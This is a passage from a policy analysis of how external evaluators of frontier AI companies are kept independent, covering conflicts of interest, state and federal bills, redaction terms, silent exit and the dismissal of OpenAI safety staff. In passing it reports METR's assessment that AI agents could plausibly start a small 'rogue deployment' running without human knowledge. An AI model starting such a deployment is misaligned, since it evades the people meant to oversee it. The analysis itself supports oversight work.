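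Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job at a company they evaluated, and before a former employee can evaluate the company. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, and a former employee may end up judging their own work or their friends'. Companies also have a reason to want these periods, which Charnock and colleagues list among the ways to protect trade secrets. Without them, an evaluator who has seen one company's methods could go straight to a competitor.

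The restriction's effect on recruitment depends on how many employers it covers. A bank examiner who can't join one bank can still join hundreds of others, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Someone barred from all of them for a year would lose access to most of the best-paid jobs in the field, which might put good people off becoming evaluators.

The same applies to people moving the other way. Suppose ten people can judge a difficult question, and six of them have recently worked for a frontier developer, two at each of three companies. Excluding all six leaves four people, while excluding people only from judging their former employer leaves eight for each company. The narrower rule seems much better for a small field, as long as a former employee who can't join the evaluation can still explain to the team how the company's systems work.

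### The dispute over AI evaluators' ties

These questions became more pressing in September 2026, when companies began promising outsiders much deeper access. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics singled out individuals at METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR.

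METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no money from frontier AI companies. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

Bak-Coleman made a broader criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026). He traced the funders and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and found that the same names recurred. A METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity with links to effective altruism.

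Bak-Coleman says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an environmental inspector with similar links to oil companies. He also applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

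METR gives a fuller account of its finances. It is funded mainly by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and pooled funds such as Longview's. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations by their employees or at their direction, but it accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies it evaluates. It promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

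The date of Christiano's appointment rules out the most obvious conflict, in which an investigator's spouse sat on the board during the investigation. That investigator should still clearly stay out of future work on OpenAI. METR's refusal of company money is a good answer to the suspicion that companies buy its verdicts, but it doesn't resolve Bak-Coleman's concern about money that reaches evaluators indirectly.

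Bak-Coleman's evidence also has limits. He says that his map of connections is incomplete, and although it shows who knows and funds whom, it doesn't show that any verdict was wrong. The oil comparison is also imperfect. A charity with oil money would presumably want lenient inspectors, whereas many effective altruists fund AI evaluation because they fear the technology. Ties to companies might make an evaluator too lenient while ties to worried donors make the same evaluator too alarmist, and an organiser can't assume that these biases cancel out.

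METR's published reviews have criticised Anthropic's evidence while agreeing with its conclusion that the risk was low, which doesn't look like simple loyalty to either side. But a few reviews can't show what a less connected evaluator would have found. A better test, following the Gujarat model, would have people from outside the usual circle repeat a random sample of the work, counting missed faults and false alarms separately.

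The shortage of experts justifies tolerating some ties, but not all of them. A rule against owning shares in the company under evaluation excludes hardly any experts, because they can sell their shares, whereas a rule against having friends in the industry might exclude nearly everyone. Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone who holds direct equity in the company, or whose immediate family does. They would also forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, as American law restricts what else a financial auditor may sell to a client. The table adds suggestions for ties that these two rules don't cover.

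| Tie to the company | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|
| Shares held by the evaluator or immediate family | Exclude the person unless they sell |
| Spouse or close relative on the board or in senior management | Exclude the person from work on that company |
| Paid advice or repairs | Exclude the whole organisation from verifying that company's claims |
| Recent employment | Exclude the person for a fixed period, but let them answer the team's questions |
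| Free use of the company's models | Disclose it, and secure the supply by contract or pay from a common fund |
| Shared donors, friends or outlook | Disclose them, and add a panel member without these ties |

The rule on advice would affect current arrangements. Goodfire, for example, couldn't verify OpenAI's claims about its training while also helping the company debug that training.

### Laws and bills on who may evaluate

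Most of the new rules cover who is qualified to evaluate AI systems, but they do much less to regulate who appoints the evaluators. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues for the American measures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who approves evaluators | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September | Government Operations Agency | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September, with registration by 2029 | Auditors register with the same agency | No |
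| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May, as a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July, with audits from 2028 | No body specified | Yes, every year |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | No licensing body | Yes, with exceptions |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, twice a year |
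| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill from July, not passed | Department of Commerce | Yes, twice a year for the largest developers |

California's SB 813 asks would-be independent verification organisations (IVOs) to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which would at least help outsiders find out who is doing this work. But a developer that dislikes the designated IVOs can choose not to use any of them.

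Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary, but a company whose system passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This may lead more companies to take part, but it also makes a favourable verdict more valuable to them. If companies can choose among the approved IVOs, the state will need to watch for companies shopping for a lenient one, which undermined Gujarat's old system. With at most five IVOs, the state could easily assign them at random.

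Illinois has the strongest requirement already in law: auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the developer still hires them. How much this protects evaluators will depend on what counts as financial independence. If auditors were only banned from owning shares in the developer or taking other contracts from it, they would still have a financial reason to please the developer so that it hires them again.

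The EU code of practice also lets developers choose their evaluators. It excuses a developer from using one if it searches early and still can't find anyone suitable. This exception is realistic in such a small field, but it gives a reluctant company a reason not to search hard.

The two federal proposals would add a national licence. A licence can exclude incompetent evaluators, and the others have a reason to be careful because they could lose theirs. But Gujarat's auditors could also lose their licences, and many still filed false reports while the plants they audited chose and paid them. The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws, so it could replace a stricter state rule on independence with a weaker one.

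Congress had passed neither proposal by 4 December, when the news site Transformer surveyed the proposed bills. Representative Lori Trahan had by then revised the FRONTIER bill. A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which is closer to how nuclear inspectors work. The company would no longer choose its evaluator, but the agency that did might have new leaders after each election.

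None of the provisions that Kalkar and colleagues describe assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common fund. A developer in Illinois could therefore comply with the law and still pick the most lenient auditor who qualifies. It could instead ask an outside body to choose the auditor and fix the fee for several years, which would make a clean report much more convincing.

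## Securing the right to publish and protection from retaliation

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to study their internal systems. A company can use that dependence to influence an evaluator it doesn't pay. It can withdraw access, allow too little time, remove evidence from the report, sue, or punish employees who talk to the evaluator. A contract that rules out one of these usually still allows the others, so an organiser has to check for all of them.

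### Losing access

In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers' browsers to study political advertising on the site. Facebook said the project broke its rules and cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research, but it didn't make Facebook restore the accounts.

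A company rarely has to retaliate, because an evaluator who fears losing access may hold back in advance. METR has been unusually open about this in its own work. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covering mid-February to mid-March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

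The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, as a notice, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval, so this was a real gain. But METR also listed several ways in which the pilot fell short of robust accountability:

- A company could leave without anyone announcing it, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
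- A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

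METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these omissions. That is plausible, since by its own account the omitted claims were weak and the removed details mostly supported points it made anyway. But METR decided which omissions mattered while it was under pressure, and readers can't check its decisions. The lack of comparisons is also a loss, because a regulator with few inspectors would want to know which of the four companies to visit first.

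Silent exit could distort a report more than any of the other concessions. Suppose ten companies join a pilot and three have a serious problem. If each company with a problem has a 50% chance of leaving and the others always stay, then on average 8.5 companies will remain and 1.5 of them will have a problem. The reported rate will be about 18%, when the true rate is 30%.

An evaluator can prevent this by publishing the list of participants at the start and announcing any departure. The public can then treat a departure as evidence of a possible problem. Even if companies without a problem also left 10% of the time for ordinary reasons, about two-thirds of those that left would have a problem. The evaluator can enforce this rule without help, but a company can still refuse to join or to take part again. A contract that guarantees access for a fixed term partly protects against an early exit,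 although a court is more likely to award damages than to restore the evaluator's access while the findings still matter.

### Running out of time

A company can also keep a finding out of a report by ending testing before anyone discovers it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

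Suppose an evaluator has the same chance of finding a particular fault on each day of work, and would need 30 days on average to find it. The evaluator would have an 18% chance of finding it in six days, the time METR and Redwood Research spent on site at OpenAI in the summer. The chance would rise to 75% in six weeks and 98% in four months. A launch date set for commercial reasons can shorten the evaluation and lower the chance of finding the fault, even if the company doesn't intend it to.

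The contract usually protects the evaluator by setting a minimum period of access. That period should start when the access works, because if a company grants a month but takes three weeks to set up the accounts, the evaluator gets only one week. The evaluator also needs the right to report that the work is unfinished, which prevents the company from presenting a short search as a finding of no problems. Apollo Research's reports on OpenAI will list the questions it couldn't assess. It is unclear how readers will treat such a list, because "no evidence of sabotage" is much easier to quote than the qualifications that follow it.

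Companies also need deadlines for reviewing drafts. A company that spends two months on a review can delay the report until the model it describes is old. METR's one-week notice period in the pilot avoided this. If the company hasn't responded by the agreed date, the evaluator should be free to publish.

### What Anthropic removed

A company can let an evaluator publish its conclusions but remove much of the evidence behind them. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions in its November report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

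METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended significantly on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. METR enforces this safeguard itself. The safeguard keeps readers from mistaking the public evidence for all the evidence, but it doesn't help them decide whether METR correctly interpreted the evidence it couldn't discuss.

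METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its review, published the same day under the same right of redaction, questioned whether the July models were still below the company's warning threshold. In May, METR had also called the evidence in an earlier risk report inadequate. So there is good evidence that METR can publish an unwelcome verdict on Anthropic, but much less evidence that outsiders can check such a verdict.

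Anthropic has good reasons to keep some things secret. It says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The case for secrecy is especially strong for this report, because evidence about what makes AI research faster can also show competitors how to speed up their own. People who worry about the pace of AI development therefore have a reason to want that evidence kept private.

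Sharing secrets with evaluators is also risky. Besides the theft of an API key in March, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. These measures make it safer to give METR access but don't reduce the risk of publishing what it learns.

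Anthropic's reason could justify removing too much, because almost any informative detail about how a leading company trains its models might help a competitor. A company that can choose what to remove on such broad grounds may remove unfavourable evidence more readily than favourable evidence, perhaps without meaning to.

Suppose 30% of the evidence in a report is unfavourable to the company, and 40% of both the favourable and the unfavourable evidence is truly secret. The company removes everything secret. The table shows what happens if it also removes some of the unfavourable evidence that isn't secret.

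| Unfavourable, non-secret evidence that the company removes | Unfavourable share of what it removed | Unfavourable share of what readers see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Half | 43% | 18% |
| All | 52% | 0% |

A reader who sees only the public version can't tell which row applies, but the evaluator has seen all the evidence. A useful safeguard is to give the evaluator the right to say whether the redacted evidence was on balance better or worse for the company than the published evidence, which can be done without revealing any secrets. An independent referee could go further by reading each redaction and certifying that it protects a real secret. The referee would have to be someone the company trusts with the material but can't dismiss.

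*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a broader objection that neither safeguard answers. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone can cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. An evaluator's verdict on these questions is therefore mostly a matter of judgment. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't debate that judgment, and the field can't develop the standards that would make later verdicts easier to check. A trustworthy referee would make a single report more credible but would do little to solve these problems.

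### Apollo Research's terms and the word "veto"

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is more specific about what may be published. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports on its findings. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

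Apollo Research can publish information from its conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for two weekends in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it, but if the logs are missing or outside the agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This is sensible because employees can misremember or talk about systems they don't know well, and a formal statement is harder for the company to disown later. But the request also reveals that somebody talked, and if only three engineers knew about those weekends, OpenAI could easily guess who it was.

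Press coverage often focuses on whether the company has a veto. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, under a headline saying that the company won't be able to silence its evaluators. That is right if a veto means the power to stop a report or change its verdict, and under the quoted terms OpenAI has no such power over Apollo Research either. But OpenAI has something close to a veto over the use of an employee's account that Apollo Research can't confirm for itself. Both companies can also leave an evaluator with little public evidence to support its conclusion, which makes the conclusion easy to dismiss.

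The terms also vary between agreements, even with the same evaluator. In October, Anthropic described a fairly narrow right to redact METR's reports. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company as limiting redactions to preset categories. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November reports, which were based on work that began in August.

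| Agreement | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted removals that it judged highly relevant |
| METR's November reports on Anthropic | Any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, announced in October | Preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whether METR thinks each redaction justified, without revealing its content |
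| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

The October terms are the best of the four for readers, because they limit what Anthropic can remove and let METR criticise its choices. It is unclear how much evidence METR could publish under them, since a category such as model architecture could cover much of what METR saw. The next report under these terms will be a better test than the November one.

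A ban on removing findings "simply because" they are unfavourable prevents the crudest censorship, but is hard to enforce because a company can nearly always give another reason. The evaluator would then have to prove that the reason was a pretext. Transluce has a right of appeal, but the final decision is still OpenAI's, made by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

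Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for, and a company can punish them for doing so. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

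OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures and "breaking the trust essential to our work". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no specifics and didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies".

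Korbak's account is different. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood.

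The accusations against the other two seem to concern different matters. Balesni had been talking to outsiders about an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and checked with his managers throughout. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. Balesni and Korbak later said in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026) that they had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

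The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, and neither has published the rules or the messages in question. Korbak could have broken a legitimate confidentiality rule while trying to help METR, so even the full record might not settle whether OpenAI treated him fairly. The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI retaliated against anyone for helping an evaluator.

The dismissals could silence other employees either way. A colleague who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know what is safe to tell METR, and the cautious response is to say less. Korbak and colleagues report that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak. They aren't neutral witnesses, but even a small drop in each person's willingness to speak can greatly reduce an evaluator's chance of learning about a problem. If 20 employees know about a problem and each has a 10% chance of mentioning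 it, the evaluator will hear about it 88% of the time. If fear reduces each person's chance to 2%, that falls to 33%.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR in November, and another with Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. The access was narrower than Altman had promised in September, but that alone doesn't show that the dismissals played a part.

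A company can prevent much of this uncertainty by writing down, before an evaluation starts, what employees may discuss and with whom. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to do this. The rules should allow conversations without a manager present and bar the company from disciplining an employee for answering an evaluator's question in good faith. According to Сизов, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. That helps, but it won't protect an employee who is later found to have said too much.

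The main weakness of such rules is that companies enforce them against themselves, and the law offers limited help. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't list outside evaluators among the people they may tell, so an engineer in California may have more protection when reporting a danger to the attorney general than when mentioning it to METR's staff.

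### Lawsuits, safe harbours and immunity

A lawsuit can make an evaluator regret publishing a report even if the company loses. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published research on hate speech on the platform. X said the research had cost it millions of dollars in advertising, but it sued over how the centre had obtained its data and didn't claim defamation. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

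The centre benefited from a California law that lets judges throw out such cases early and makes the losing company pay the defendant's legal fees. Not every state has such a law. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is also in a weaker position than the centre was, because the company can sue for breaching it, and a judge may have to examine the details before deciding whether the claim has merit.

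AI companies' terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that finds faults, so independent researchers who try to get past a model's safeguards risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and either to let an outside body, such as a university, help decide who qualifies or to give researchers a fair way to appeal.

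Both promises would make it much safer for someone outside a company to test the biological weapon claim on the public model. A researcher could cite the legal promise in court if the company broke it. But the company would first have to agree to it, and the two sides could still dispute what counts as "good faith". The promise also wouldn't bind prosecutors, or other companies whose systems a test might affect. Embedded evaluators need different protection, because their main legal risk is the confidentiality agreement they sign. Their contract should state that the company can't sue over a published conclusion, and that any claim for leaked secrets has to identify the secret.

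A law could protect evaluators without a company's consent. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, contains an immunity clause. A clause that blocks lawsuits by the company under evaluation would let an evaluator publish an unwelcome finding with less fear. But if the clause also blocks lawsuits by the public, an evaluator who carelessly clears a dangerous model will owe nothing to the people it harms, and will have less reason to be careful. A sensible clause would protect evaluators from company lawsuits over honest findings but leave them liable for inventing results or deliberately leaking secrets.

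### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September covers most of these channels. It lists its conditions under five headings: independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. The table includes the conditions that affect what evaluators can say.

| Condition | What it prevents | Who can enforce it today | What it leaves open |
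|---|---|---|---|
| Full editorial control | The company rewriting a verdict | The evaluator, by refusing other terms | Evaluators softening their own reports to keep access |
| Openness about methods, access and terms | Readers mistaking a narrow check for a broad one | The evaluator, if the confidentiality agreement allows it | Whether the hidden evidence supports the verdict |
| Time-limited redaction, for listed interests only | Endless review, and removal of merely embarrassing facts | A court, if the contract includes it | How broadly the company reads each interest |
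| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Managers hiding bad news from directors | The board | Directors who read the warning and do nothing |
| Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and secure funding | Fear of ruin over one report | A court or the funder | A company that quietly picks someone else next time |
| Candid one-to-one talks with staff | Managers controlling what employees say | The company | Discipline of staff afterwards |

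The redaction condition is weaker than it looks. It permits redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic could probably have defended many of its November redactions as protecting intellectual property. The condition also limits how long a company can take to make redactions but not how long they last, so a company could finish its review in a week and keep the evidence secret permanently. An organiser could also ask for the redactions to expire. Information that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be of little use to one two years later, and publishing it then would at least let researchers check whether the evaluator had judged it well.

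The signatories acknowledge that their list is incomplete, and want conditions like these to become standard and enforceable. They point to AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for outside evaluations, and cite work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early examples of its adoption. METR's example is the pilot with four companies, which allowed silent exit, so adopting the standard doesn't by itself guarantee the accountability that METR said its pilot lacked. Readers who see AEF-1 on a report should still check the terms on exit and redaction.

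No company has to accept these terms. On the day the letter came out, Anthropic wrote that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. AEF-1 already existed, so Anthropic presumably meant that the industry had not agreed on a standard. Until a law or a regulator requires such terms, evaluators can only enforce them by turning down work. That is much easier if they all insist on the same minimum, because a company that can find another evaluator on weaker terms has little reason to concede.

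### Taking a finding to the board or the government

If a company won't let an evaluator publish an urgent finding, the evaluator needs someone else to tell. The board is usually the quickest choice, because it can order managers to delay a launch or fix a fault without making any secret public. The evaluator should be able to contact directors without asking management, and should get a written answer by a fixed date. But directors have a duty to the company, and they may be reluctant to release a finding that would harm it.

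A legislature may be able to do little about redactions, as a recent exchange shows. On 27 November the chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White said the redactions protected highly commercially sensitive material that could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

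That description of the problem is fair, but for now Anthropic alone decides how to make the trade-off. Commons committees can demand papers but have few practical ways to punish a refusal, particularly by a company based abroad. They also publish much of what they receive, which makes them poorly suited to holding trade secrets.

A specialist public body would be a better recipient. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff already handle confidential information about models. If Anthropic agreed, the institute could read the full report and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusion, without revealing that evidence. This would give METR's reasoning a second review. The European Commission is in a stronger position, because the EU's AI Act lets it demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine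 those that refuse.

An organiser can prepare for such a dispute by naming the public body in the contract. The clause would let the evaluator report specified findings to that body without the company's permission, along with any evidence the company has redacted, and would bar the company from treating this as a breach of confidentiality. The specified findings should include at least evidence of an imminent catastrophe and evidence that the company has misled the public about a serious risk. If the danger is imminent, the evaluator should be able to report it the same day, without waiting for the board to reply. The clause can't make the public body act, so the evaluator should keep the right to publish that it made a report, and when, even if the contents have to stay secret.
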